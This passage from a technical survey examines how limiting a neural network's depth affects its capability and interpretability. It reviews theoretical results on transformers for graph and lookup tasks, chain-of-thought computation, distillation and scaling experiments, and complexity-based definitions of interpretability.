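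Width substitutes for depth much better on some other tasks. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) study transformers that receive one token per node of a graph, listing that node's connections. They keep the number of layers constant and ask how wide the model must be. The table omits constant factors and, in the second and third rows, powers of the logarithm.

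| Task on a graph with n nodes | Width | For 1,000 nodes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a node's connections | log n | 10 | Enough |
| Find two nodes that point to each other | n | 1,000 | Enough, and proved necessary |
| Tell one ring from two | n | 1,000 | Enough, and necessary if the cycle conjecture holds |
| Count triangles | n^(5/3) | 100,000 | Enough |
| Check that path fragments form one tour using every edge once | Almost n² | Almost 1,000,000 | Necessary if the cycle conjecture holds |

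A width of the order of n² is enough for any task, because one token can then hold the whole graph.

The one-or-two-rings problem shows that a lower bound on depth can depend heavily on width. If the conjecture holds, a model much narrower than n needs about log n layers, but two layers are enough once the width is proportional to n. The graph has only n edges, so the first layer can gather them all in one token, and the feedforward part then solves the problem there. A similar method can decide whether any given graph is connected, meaning that a path exists between every two nodes. It first uses a random compression to shrink the graph to about n·log³ n bits, and it succeeds with high probability. If the constant factor is 1, though, the compressed graph is smaller than the full n² bits only above about 1,000 nodes.

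In these results, depth means the number of attention layers. Yehudai and colleagues assume that the feedforward part of a layer can compute any function of its token, so it can do a long computation without adding to the depth. In a real transformer, the feedforward part has just one hidden layer, so the limits on shallow feedforward networks apply to it.

Extra depth is a poor substitute for width when a transformer has to find two nodes in a graph that point to each other. The product of width, heads, precision and layers must be at least proportional to n, the number of nodes, so a model with a tenth of the width needs about ten times the layers if heads and precision stay the same. This bound is proven without any conjecture, but it assumes the model receives the graph as one list of connections per node. If every node has at most d connections, a single layer of width d·log n is enough.

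Yehudai and colleagues also trained models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. The tasks were to decide whether a graph of 50 or 100 nodes is connected and to count its triangles and rings of four nodes. All the models reached similar accuracy, but the shallow ones were much faster to train and run, probably because a GPU can process a layer in parallel across its width but must process layers one after another.

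This is good evidence that capping depth can add no expense, or even save money, when a model is wider than its problem is large. It is weaker evidence about long chains of steps, because the one-layer model's width exceeded the number of nodes in every graph. Also, many kinds of random graph are usually disconnected because a node has no connections, which a model can detect without following any path.

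Merrill and Sabharwal solve the connectivity problem with depth instead. For every pair of nodes, the network records whether a path of one step connects them, then a path of up to two steps, then four, and so on. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n nodes, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes. But the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 nodes, so the deep solution takes a lot of computation too.

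In November 2026, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* made a similar comparison for depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph until it reaches a dead end and then backs up. To choose the next node, a single attention layer has to carry on the order of N² bits to the output, while two layers need about N·log N bits each. If N is 1,000 and the constants are 1, that is a million bits for the single layer and 10,000 for each of the two. The one-layer bound comes from the same game between Alice and Bob as the bound for induction. Adding further layers exponentially increases how far ahead the model can look.

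### A lower bound without a conjecture

For more than one layer, the lower bounds on hops and on tracking cups rely on unproved conjectures. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first lower bound for several layers without such a conjecture. Their task is to look up values in L tables, one after another, where each lookup after the first uses the previous result and one more word of a question. The question comes at the end of the prompt, after the tables, which appear in the reverse of the order in which they are used.

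The doubling trick doesn't work when the tables come before the question in the prompt. In a standard language model, a token can't see the tokens after it, so the processing of the tables can't depend on the question. If the network combined two tables in advance, the result would have to work for every possible question. A transformer with L + 1 layers can do the lookups at a size that grows only as a power of log n, but with L layers, the product of heads, dimension and precision must exceed n^(1/2^(4L)).

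The proof treats each table as a player and each layer as a round of messages. In every round, players later in the prompt can question the earlier ones, but the earlier ones don't remember what they were asked. After each round, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible tables that the later players still can't tell apart. After L rounds, this set is too large for all its members to have the same correct answer, so the transformer must get some of them wrong.

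Vardi and Shamir's barrier does not block this proof, because the proof relies on tokens being unable to attend to later tokens. If every token could attend to the whole prompt, about log L layers would be enough. Proving a comparable bound for transformers without this restriction would settle open problems about threshold circuits.

The bound proves that each extra layer adds something, but it is too weak to matter in practice. For L = 2 the exponent is 1/256, so the bound rules out a two-layer transformer with a product of 100 only when the prompt is longer than 10^512 tokens.

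*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the result to models in which some layers use linear attention, which saves compute by condensing all earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. A small model with L − 1 layers of full attention can't do the L lookups even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each full-attention layer, which is 134 million for L = 3. This bound also applies only at astronomical lengths, but it suggests that the kind of layer can matter more than the number of layers.

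### Writing the steps down

A transformer that may write out its intermediate results needs very little depth. Chen and colleagues note that a single layer can do their L lookups if it writes down each result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They show that a transformer of fixed depth, with vectors whose dimension grows like log n, can compute any circuit of T gates (AND, OR or NOT) by writing T tokens.

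Each token is the output of one gate. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, the first gate computes NOT of the first input, and the second gate computes AND of that result and the second input. The model writes 1 for the first gate. For the second gate, attention fetches that 1 and the second input, the feedforward part combines them, and the model writes another 1. The vector that marks each position also encodes which gate comes next and where that gate's inputs are.

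Each token the model writes returns a result to the first layer, so the model can use its full depth to compute the next gate. The content of the tokens matters too. In an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered at once. Li and colleagues attribute this to the dots carrying no intermediate results.

A very short chain of thought adds almost no computational power to a transformer. Ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, and a wide, shallow circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. A chain whose length grows like the logarithm of the input length has only polynomially many possible contents, so it doesn't take a fixed-depth transformer beyond fixed-depth circuits, as Li and colleagues show. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds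 that a logarithmic chain adds little and that a chain proportional to the input length adds more.

Li and colleagues tested this on four tasks, including combining rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on that task was mostly around 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. With a chain, even shallow models did well, and a single layer was enough for another of the tasks, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a prime.

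A chain of thought also gives a model more information during training, which could explain the improvement without any appeal to depth. To check, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results directly from the input, without reading back any they had written. These models did far worse on the serial tasks, especially at low depth. On adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, which is easy to do in parallel, shallow models of this kind did well unless the sequences were long. The extra information therefore accounts for little of the gain on serial tasks. (During testing, the models with a chain saw the correct earlier steps, but they had to predict every step correctly to count as right.)

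The drawback is the number of tokens, because each one takes another pass through the whole model, and that pass cannot start until the previous token is finished.

| Task | Layers without writing | Tokens written at fixed depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hops | 11 | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 rearrangements | 45 | About 1,000 |

Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer model following k hops in a text of N tokens must write at least k tokens, or the product of its number of heads, dimension and precision must be of the order of N/k⁶. The second condition is easy to meet unless the text is very long. For ten hops in a text of a million tokens, N/k⁶ is 1.

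A cap on depth therefore limits a language model much less than a network that has to answer in one pass, provided the model may write at length. People would also read the steps it writes to oversee it. But a task with many steps doesn't force a model to write them. Since 21 layers are enough for a million hops, a model with 60 layers could in principle, without writing anything, make as many hops as a text of a million tokens allows. Only tasks without such a shortcut require a long chain of written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal give computing a circuit's output as a likely example, because complexity theorists believe that even a depth growing like a power of log n is not enough for it.

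## How wide shallow networks perform when trained

Theorists build the functions in depth separation theorems to be hard for shallow networks. To measure how much limiting depth hurts performance on ordinary data, researchers have trained shallow and deep networks on the same speech, images and text. Halving the number of layers has usually hurt performance only slightly. Using only one or two layers has made almost no difference on some small tasks, such as classifying film reviews, but has hurt performance a lot in image recognition and language modelling.

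### Learning to imitate a deep network

In the early 2010s deep networks overtook shallow ones in speech recognition, and nobody knew whether the depth itself was responsible. Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tested this on TIMIT, a collection of recorded English speech in which a network has to identify each speech sound. They trained shallow networks to copy the outputs of deep ones, a method now called distillation:

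1. They trained nine deep convolutional networks on labelled speech and averaged their outputs. This group was the teacher.
2. For each of 1.1 million short stretches of speech, they recorded the teacher's 183 scores, one for every possible answer.
3. They trained a student with one hidden layer to reproduce those scores, and threw the original labels away.

Scores carry more information than labels, which only identify the right answer. Teacher scores of 10, 20 and 30 for three answers correspond to probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.9999. A student trained to reproduce the scores also learns that the second answer is much more plausible than the first.

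| Network | Hidden layers | Learned from | Parameters | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 units | 1 | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | 1 | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Deep | 3 | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Deep, convolutional | 4 | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Teacher (nine networks) | 4 each | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| Shallow, 8,000 units | 1 | Teacher | 12 million | 21.6% |
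| Shallow, 400,000 units | 1 | Teacher | 180 million | 20.0% |

The shallow network performed worse than a deep one of the same size when trained on labels, and giving it 15 times as many parameters did not help. It performed slightly better than the network with three hidden layers when trained on the teacher's outputs instead.

A shallow network that successfully imitates a deep one shows that suitable weights exist. One hidden layer and 12 million parameters are enough for a 21.6% error rate on this task, so the 23.1% rate after training on labels must come from the training method. Ba and Caruana found that shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit, meaning that they learned accidents of the training examples, before they became as accurate as the deep ones. A designer who wants a shallow network for legibility may therefore still need a deep network, but only to train the shallow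 one.

The comparison favours the shallow networks, because the student was trained on the outputs of nine networks and the deep network only on labels. A deep student trained the same way might also have improved.

Ba and Caruana also tried CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Fully connected networks did badly on it at any depth, so they gave the student one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The student misclassified 14.2% of images, compared with 21.8% for a network of the same design trained on labels and 12.0% for a single deep network of the kind that made up the teacher. But the student had about 30 times as many parameters as that deep network.

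### Several convolutional layers for images

Two years later a group that included Caruana repeated the image experiment with equal parameter budgets. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) answers its title question with "Yes, they do" in its abstract.

When a student network fails to imitate its teacher, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because the student may have had poor training settings. Urban and colleagues therefore ran an automated search over learning rates, layer widths and other settings for every kind of student. All the students had the same teacher, a group of 16 deep networks with an accuracy of 93.8%.

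| Student | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 3 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.8% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

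The biggest difference in the table comes from convolution, which raises accuracy far more than adding ordinary layers does. Accuracy falls slightly beyond three ordinary layers.

Among the convolutional students, though, depth matters a great deal. At the largest size, going from one convolutional layer to four cuts the errors from 12.3% to 7.4%. Width is a poor substitute: two convolutional layers with 1 million parameters did slightly better than one with 31.6 million. (Each of these students also has an ordinary hidden layer, so by the convention used here the students with one and four convolutional layers have depths 3 and 6.)

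The best single deep network that Urban and colleagues trained on labels had eight convolutional layers and an accuracy of 92.8%, barely above the best student with four. So a network trained to imitate a teacher still needed three or four convolutional layers, about half as many, to perform about as well. Imitation also helped the shallowest networks most. With 10 million parameters, it raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for networks with one convolutional layer and by less than one point for those with four.

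Goyal, Bochkovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Non-deep Networks*, worked on a harder task, ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. At the time, most of the leading networks on ImageNet had at least 30 layers. Their network, ParNet, has 12 layers, most of them divided into three parallel streams that process the image at different resolutions and join near the end.

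One version of ParNet classified 77.7% of the test images correctly, about the same as a 50-layer ResNet, a standard deep image network (77.5%), but it used twice as many parameters and over three times as much computation. The largest version reached 78.6%, a percentage point below a 101-layer ResNet. The headline figure of 80.7% also required longer training, higher-resolution images and averaging over ten crops of each image. With its streams spread over three GPUs, ParNet processed 249 images a second, compared with 207 for the 50-layer ResNet, but on one GPU it processed only 154.

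A limit of twelve layers is a mild restriction, since it is twice the depth of Urban and colleagues' best student networks and still allows a long chain of composition. For the sawtooth function, a depth limit requires an impractically large network only when the limit is very small. ParNet's threefold increase in computation is about what one would expect from a mild limit.

A shallower network can match a deeper one in accuracy without learning the same function. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) compared wide and deep ResNets of similar overall accuracy on ImageNet and found systematic differences in their mistakes. The wide ones were slightly better at recognising scenes, and the deep ones at recognising consumer goods. Working out how a wide network does a task therefore does not by itself explain the deep network it replaced.

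### A single wide layer of attention

The most favourable results for very shallow transformers come from Brown, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Attention Is the Way Forward for Transformers?*. They compared a transformer with six layers of eight attention heads to versions with the same 48 heads split evenly across three layers, two layers or one. For the task with the longest inputs, they used 16 heads in total, in four layers, two or one. They tested ten kinds of attention and trained each model from scratch three times.

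Two of the four tasks were to decide whether a film review is positive, with the review split into tokens in one task and bytes in the other. The third, ListOps, was to evaluate nested operations on digits, such as finding the maximum of 4, 1 and the smaller of 7 and 2. The fourth was to decide whether two scientific papers are related. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten kinds of attention.

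| Task | Deepest model | One wide layer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, tokens | 84.8% | 84.7% | 50% |
| Film reviews, bytes | 61.2% | 60.8% | 50% |
| ListOps | 34.2% | 35.7% | 10% |
| Related papers | 63.9% | 64.0% | 50% |

Across all four tasks, the single-layer network was 0.3 points ahead. It was also 3.1 times as fast on a CPU and 1.9 times as fast on a GPU, because it doesn't have to run several layers in sequence. With standard attention, it processed a film review in bytes in 13 milliseconds instead of 40.

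The wide model did this with fewer parameters, because each layer has its own feedforward part and Brown and colleagues did not enlarge that part when they merged the layers. By their formula, excluding token vectors, the six-layer model for film reviews has about 19 million parameters and the single-layer model has about 8 million. They also argue that a single layer is easier to interpret.

The wide models did better than the deep ones on ListOps, where one would expect depth to matter because the operations are nested. This is weaker evidence against the need for depth than it seems. During training, a model's accuracy typically stayed at 17–20% and then sometimes jumped to 36–38%, and wide models made the jump more often. Nearly half of their average advantage comes from Linformer attention, whose deep models averaged 29.9% and varied widely between runs. No model got much beyond 37%.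 None had learned to evaluate the nested operations reliably, so the results can't show whether a single layer could.

The other tasks seem to need little capacity of any sort. Brown and colleagues trained a single layer with only eight heads, the same number as one layer of the deep model. It scored 84.0% on tokenized film reviews, compared with 85.5% for the wide layer, when both used standard attention. It also beat the six-layer model on ListOps.

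One exception was a Longformer variant in which each token can attend only to tokens within a window of 512. This model needs several layers to pass information from window to window. Its accuracy on byte-level film reviews fell from 61.6% to 57.5% when it had a single layer instead of several.

These models were tiny even by 2022 standards, and the ones used to match papers had fewer than a million parameters, not counting token vectors. Brown and colleagues recommend wide, shallow transformers only for small models on language tasks, and leave open whether the result holds for much larger models and datasets.

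### Depth and width in language models

Researchers usually judge a language model by its loss, which is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and a loss 0.1 nats higher means roughly 10% less probability on the right token.

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 language models on web text, with 2 to 80 layers and 27 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 had a loss of 2.298 nats, while a deeper model with 64 layers of width 2,816 had a higher loss of 2.417. At around 1 billion parameters, the best of five models had 24 layers, and at 3 billion the best had 40.

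The two largest models differ in more than shape, since the 64-layer one has 7% fewer parameters and used 10% less computation. These differences probably explain little of the gap. In the scaling law that Fahim and Karim cite, loss is proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −0.076, so having 7% fewer parameters would raise the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Each model was also trained only once.

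A more serious problem is that Fahim and Karim trained all 30 models with the same learning rate. Each block in a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so more blocks mean a larger total change, and settings that suit a shallow model may not suit a deep one. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, call this an important confounder in studies of depth and width. Their remedy, CompleteP, scales down each block's output in proportion to the number of blocks and adjusts several other settings to match. The best learning rate for a 2-layer model then stays best up to 128 layers.

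Dey and colleagues used this method to train models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors. Designers often make a transformer about 100 times as wide as it is deep, which at that size means 23 layers of width 2,300. With CompleteP, a width-to-depth ratio of 10, or about 108 layers of width 1,080, was still close to the best. Fahim and Karim's 80-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters has a ratio of 13, but its loss was 0.16 nats higher than their 24-layer model's. Much of the harm Fahim and Karim attribute to depth therefore probably comes from the training settings. They concede that the effect may be milder with techniques that stabilise deep networks.

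Fahim and Karim also recommend that depth grow as C^0.12 and width as C^0.34, where C is the training computation. With ten times the computation, a model would have 1.3 times the layers and 2.2 times the width. These exponents deserve little weight. Fahim and Karim derived them from the constants of an older scaling law instead of fitting them to the 30 models. The loss at that step of the derivation depends only on the number of parameters, so it cannot determine the best shape, and putting the constants into the final formula gives 0.28 for both exponents. Their best model with 3 billion parameters also breaks their rule of thumb, which is never to use more than 2.5·ln(width) layers. The model has 40 layers and a width of 2,432, for which the rule allows only 19.

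Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, did fit exponents, to about 200 results from an earlier scaling study known as Chinchilla. They model the loss as

L = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

where m is the width, ℓ the number of layers, D the amount of training data, and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. The best fit has α = 0.98 ± 0.08 and β = 1.2 ± 0.3. The part of the loss that comes from limited depth is therefore roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, and doubling the number of layers about halves it. The width term behaves in the same way, which implies that width and depth should grow in proportion to each other.

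To find out why, Liu and colleagues followed the vectors of individual tokens through Pythia, a family of open language models. The first and last layers turn a token's vector by a large angle, close to 90 degrees. Nearly all the layers in between turn it by a similar small angle, and the angle shrinks in proportion as the model gets deeper. If each layer built a new level of abstraction on the one below, easy tokens should stop changing early. Only 0.4% of tokens did, and those that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents. Successive changes also point in nearly unrelated directions, so the layers are not taking small steps along a smooth path. What remains is that many layers attempt much the same correction and their errors partly cancel:

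1. Each of ℓ layers contributes about 1/ℓ of the total change, with an error of the order of 1/ℓ.
2. If the errors are independent, the sum of ℓ of them grows only like √ℓ times a single one, so the total error is of the order of 1/√ℓ.
3. Near the best output, the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives 1/ℓ.

Liu and colleagues reproduced the exponent with small networks that imitated a 128-layer network whose layers had unrelated random weights. They cannot exclude other mechanisms that would give the same law, and they think layers probably form groups with different functions, with the averaging taking place within each group. Nguyen and colleagues had seen something similar. Image networks that were large for their training data contained long runs of layers with nearly identical contents, and deleting some of these layers hardly affected accuracy.

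This is a very different use of depth from the one in the separation theorems, where every layer builds on the previous one and none is replaceable. If most layers in a language model only average out errors, a moderate cap on depth makes the model somewhat less accurate without taking away any particular ability. But in this formula width cannot make up for the missing layers, because the term b/ℓ stays the same however large m becomes. (Liu and colleagues left out terms that combine width and depth, because they expected these to be minor when both are large.)

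### What average loss can hide

A model with a slightly higher average loss may be much worse at tasks with many steps. Suppose one token in 200 requires several steps of reasoning. If a shallow model does 2 nats worse on each of those tokens and the same on the rest, its average loss is only 0.01 nats higher. Fahim and Karim's 12-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters had an average loss 0.03 nats higher than their 24-layer model, but we can't tell from the average which tokens account for the difference.

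The best direct evidence comes from Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They trained language models of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters at many depths, widening the feedforward parts of the shallower models to keep each parameter count fixed. They then trained the models further on tasks that require combining familiar elements in new ways. For example, a model that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence during this training might have to translate a sentence with "hedgehog" as the object into a logical formula.

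Deeper models did better on these tasks, but they were also better language models in general. To separate the two effects, Petty and colleagues went back to the point in each deep model's training when its loss equalled a shallow model's final loss. Starting from there, the deeper models still generalised better, so two models with the same average loss can differ in what they can do.

On three of the four tasks, however, accuracy levelled off somewhere between two and six layers. Even the deepest models failed on sentences with new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training, so adding layers did not solve the part of the problem that looks most like a long computation.

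Later studies measure reasoning more directly. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) used cellular automata, rows of cells that all change by the same local rule. The models had to predict the row several steps ahead, under rules that weren't in the training data. The task became much harder with each further step, and longer computations needed more layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, reports that models answering without written steps also need a minimum number of layers for questions that combine several facts. The small transformers trained on hops and rearrangements showed the same pattern.

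Large models may not make much use of their depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured which layers of the Llama and Qwen models influence the answer. The later layers did not matter more for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more hops, though they should have if harder problems took longer chains of computation. Within an arithmetic problem, the later steps did not use more depth than the earlier ones.

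So a cap on depth would threaten an ability that small models acquire when the training task requires it, and that large models trained on general text seem to use rather little. This offers some reassurance about moderate caps, but it does not imply that the large models could answer the same questions with a handful of layers. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili, compared a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer one. Both had 1.01 billion parameters outside the token vectors and used the same amount of computation. The deeper model scored consistently higher on an average of six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Poorly tuned settings probably don't explain the gap, since they would normally hurt the deeper model.

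### Removing some layers and removing nearly all

In Petty and colleagues' experiment, the best models at the three sizes had 5, 12 and 24 layers. The one-layer models' loss was higher by 0.46, 0.62 and 0.69 nats respectively. At the largest size, the one-layer model therefore gave the right token half as much probability as the best model did. Adding a second layer closed a large part of the gap, and going from two layers to four closed much less.

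Some of this gap may come from having too few attention heads. Petty and colleagues kept the number of heads per layer constant, so their one-layer model has one twenty-fourth as many heads as their 24-layer model. Brown and colleagues instead kept the total number of heads constant. A single layer also has particular trouble with induction, which two small layers can do easily.

Fahim and Karim's full results include four two-layer models, and how these compare with deeper models of the same size depends on how one counts parameters. A wide model has longer token vectors, so its vocabulary tables make up much of its parameter count. The comparison table therefore matches the two widest of the four with deeper models in two ways, by all their parameters and by only those inside the blocks.

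| Matched by | Two-layer model | Deeper model | Extra loss with two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | Width 1,024 (129 million) | 24 layers, width 512 (127 million) | 0.07 nats |
| All parameters | Width 1,536 (212 million) | 8 layers, width 1,024 (204 million) | 0.15 nats |
| Blocks only | Width 1,024 (25 million) | 8 layers, width 512 (25 million) | None |
| Blocks only | Width 1,536 (57 million) | 16 layers, width 512 (50 million) | 0.12 nats |

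By either count, having only two layers hurts the larger model more. Widening the two-layer model from 1,024 to 1,536 raised its loss slightly, from 3.54 to 3.56. With 16 layers, the same widening reduced the loss from 3.13 to 3.05. The two-layer model may have had an unsuitable learning rate, or its loss may have reached the kind of floor that Liu and colleagues' formula predicts when depth is fixed.

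If the depth term is b/ℓ, as in that formula, lowering a cap on depth adds much more loss when the model is already shallow. Cutting a model from 32 layers to 16 adds b/32 to the loss, while cutting it from 16 layers to one adds another 15b/16, 30 times as much. The actual increase for very shallow models could be larger still, because the averaging argument applies only to the similar layers in the middle. In models of every depth that Liu and colleagues examined, the first and last layers do something different, and a two-layer model would have only those layers.

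The layers that can be removed with little loss in performance are therefore in the middle of a deep stack, and the remaining model still has a dozen or more blocks, each with millions of weights.

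## Whether a shallower network is easier to understand

A shallow network is easier to understand than a deep one when the task takes few steps. When the task takes many steps, the shallow network has to list cases that the deep one would compute, and the list can be too long to read. Even networks with one or two layers can be hard to explain.

### Reading the weights of a single layer

Units in a network's first hidden layer are the easiest to describe because they depend directly on the inputs. Units in later layers combine earlier units, so their definitions become less direct with each layer. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) gives this as a reason to use only two layers in networks that learn logical rules. Each hidden unit there is an AND of conditions, such as "over 60 and not a smoker", and the output is true if at least one hidden unit is true. Two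 layers of this kind can express any logical formula.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made a similar case for language models. They studied transformers with a single layer of attention and no feedforward part. The output of such a model is a sum, in which one term depends only on the current token and each attention head adds another. With no other layer in the way, one can multiply a head's weight matrices together and obtain two tables, each with an entry for every pair of tokens:

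1. The first table gives the score with which each possible current token attends to each possible earlier token.
2. The second table shows how attending to an earlier token makes each possible next token more or less likely.

Together the tables contain associations between three tokens. For example, if the current token is "in" and "keep" came earlier, a head may attend to "keep" and make "mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues could also use the tables to find errors without running the model. A head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the second table does not depend on the current token.

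But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, and a model with 12 heads has 24 such tables, plus one for the current token alone. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database, and admit that there is "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". They also had much less success with feedforward layers, which ordinary transformers do have.

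A single table entry doesn't determine a token's effect, either. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if another earlier token has a much higher score, "keep" gets almost no weight. One head's tables also may not show a whole association. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* suggests that a model with more associations for an earlier token than it has heads may store them in overlapping form.

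With a second attention layer, the tables are no longer enough to explain the network, but the explanation can be shorter. The rule "if B followed A earlier, predict B after A" describes the induction task for all 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models worked more like a computer program than a look-up table.

A single-layer transformer is easier to interpret because in the first layer, each vector still represents only its own token. If a review contains the word "terrible", first-layer attention to its position is attention to that word, while in later layers the vector there also contains information from the rest of the review. Brown and colleagues, whose single wide layer matched deeper transformers on small tasks, argue instead that it is easier to interpret because there is only one layer of attention patterns to inspect. But their six-layer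 and one-layer models both have 48 heads, so the number of patterns is the same.

As evidence, Brown and colleagues show the attention weights for two film reviews they wrote themselves. In the first, which the model classified as strongly negative, the weights pointed to "terrible". In the second, which the model classified as weakly positive, the largest weight was on "The". They suggest that the model had low confidence because it did not identify "loved" as important. This is plausible, but they did not test whether seeing the weights helps people predict the model's decisions.

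### Many attention patterns for the same task

Attention patterns can be misleading even in very small models. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to complete sequences of brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")", because "[" is already closed. The obvious method is to attend to the last unclosed bracket, and a model that did this would be easy to understand.

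A transformer can also solve the task by attending equally to every bracket:

1. The first layer records each bracket's type and how deeply it is nested.
2. The second layer averages all the vectors. The vectors of a matching pair cancel out, so after "( [ ]" only the contribution of "(" is left.
3. The feedforward part works out from the average which brackets are still open, and picks the most deeply nested one.

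Here the attention pattern is flat and contains no information about the task. Wen and colleagues prove that, if the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting level, a two-layer model can be optimal at every length only if matching brackets cancel out. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition. Their construction needs a six-layer feedforward part, deeper than in a real transformer, but trained models with flat attention still reached over 99% accuracy.

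Ordinary training didn't favour the obvious method. Wen and colleagues trained models with a single head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all reached at least 97% accuracy on sequences like those in training. On one test sequence, attention patterns differed by an average of 2.2 between pairs of these models, on a scale where random patterns differ by 2.85. When they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and nesting level, the average difference fell to 0.24. This restriction made the models far more alike without changing the number of layers, but most of their patterns still didn't match the obvious method.

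Individual weight matrices can be misleading in the same way. Wen and colleagues prove that deleting different weights from a large random transformer can produce two models that compute different functions but share any chosen matrix. None of this rules out understanding a model as a whole. But a designer who limits a transformer to one or two layers to read its attention patterns will also have to work out what the vectors contain and what the feedforward parts do with them.

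### How hard it is to answer questions about a network

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose a definition of interpretability that does not depend on people's impressions. Under this definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another if it takes less computation to answer certain questions about its decisions.

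Suppose a network approves a loan if the applicant has at least two of three things: a job, savings and a guarantor. It approves an applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor.

- The minimum change is the smallest number of inputs that one must flip to change the decision. Here it is one, because losing either the job or the savings is enough.
- A smallest sufficient reason is a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are. Here it is the job and the savings.
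- Counting completions means fixing some inputs and counting how many settings of the rest lead to approval. If the applicant has a job, three of the four remaining combinations do.

It is feasible to try every combination of flips with three inputs, but with 100 inputs there are about 17 trillion ways to flip ten of them. The table shows which models allow a much faster method than trying them all.

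| Question | Single weighted sum | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Fast | Hard | Harder still |
| Counting completions | Hard | Fast | Hard |

A "fast" method runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, and a "hard" problem has no fast method unless standard beliefs in complexity theory are wrong.

These categories do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. For the minimum change, one hidden layer is enough. Barceló and colleagues base their proof on the vertex cover problem, which amounts to posting as few guards as possible at the junctions of a town so that every street has a guard at one or both ends. Each input stands for a junction and is 1 if a guard is there and 0 otherwise. Each street has a unit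 ReLU(1 − u − v), where u and v are the inputs for its two ends. The unit outputs 1 if the street is unguarded and 0 otherwise, so the network can output 1 exactly when the units add up to 0. Starting from a town without guards, the minimum change is the smallest number of guards that covers every street.

A network with only two hidden units can be hard to interpret. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) proves that most of the interpretability questions it considers become computationally hard once two linear models vote on a decision. Suppose each input determines whether a particular number is added to a total. One model outputs 1 if the total is at least some target, and the other outputs 1 if it is at most that target. Both output 1 only when the total equals the target, and finding out whether any selection of numbers does this is hard when the numbers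 have many digits.

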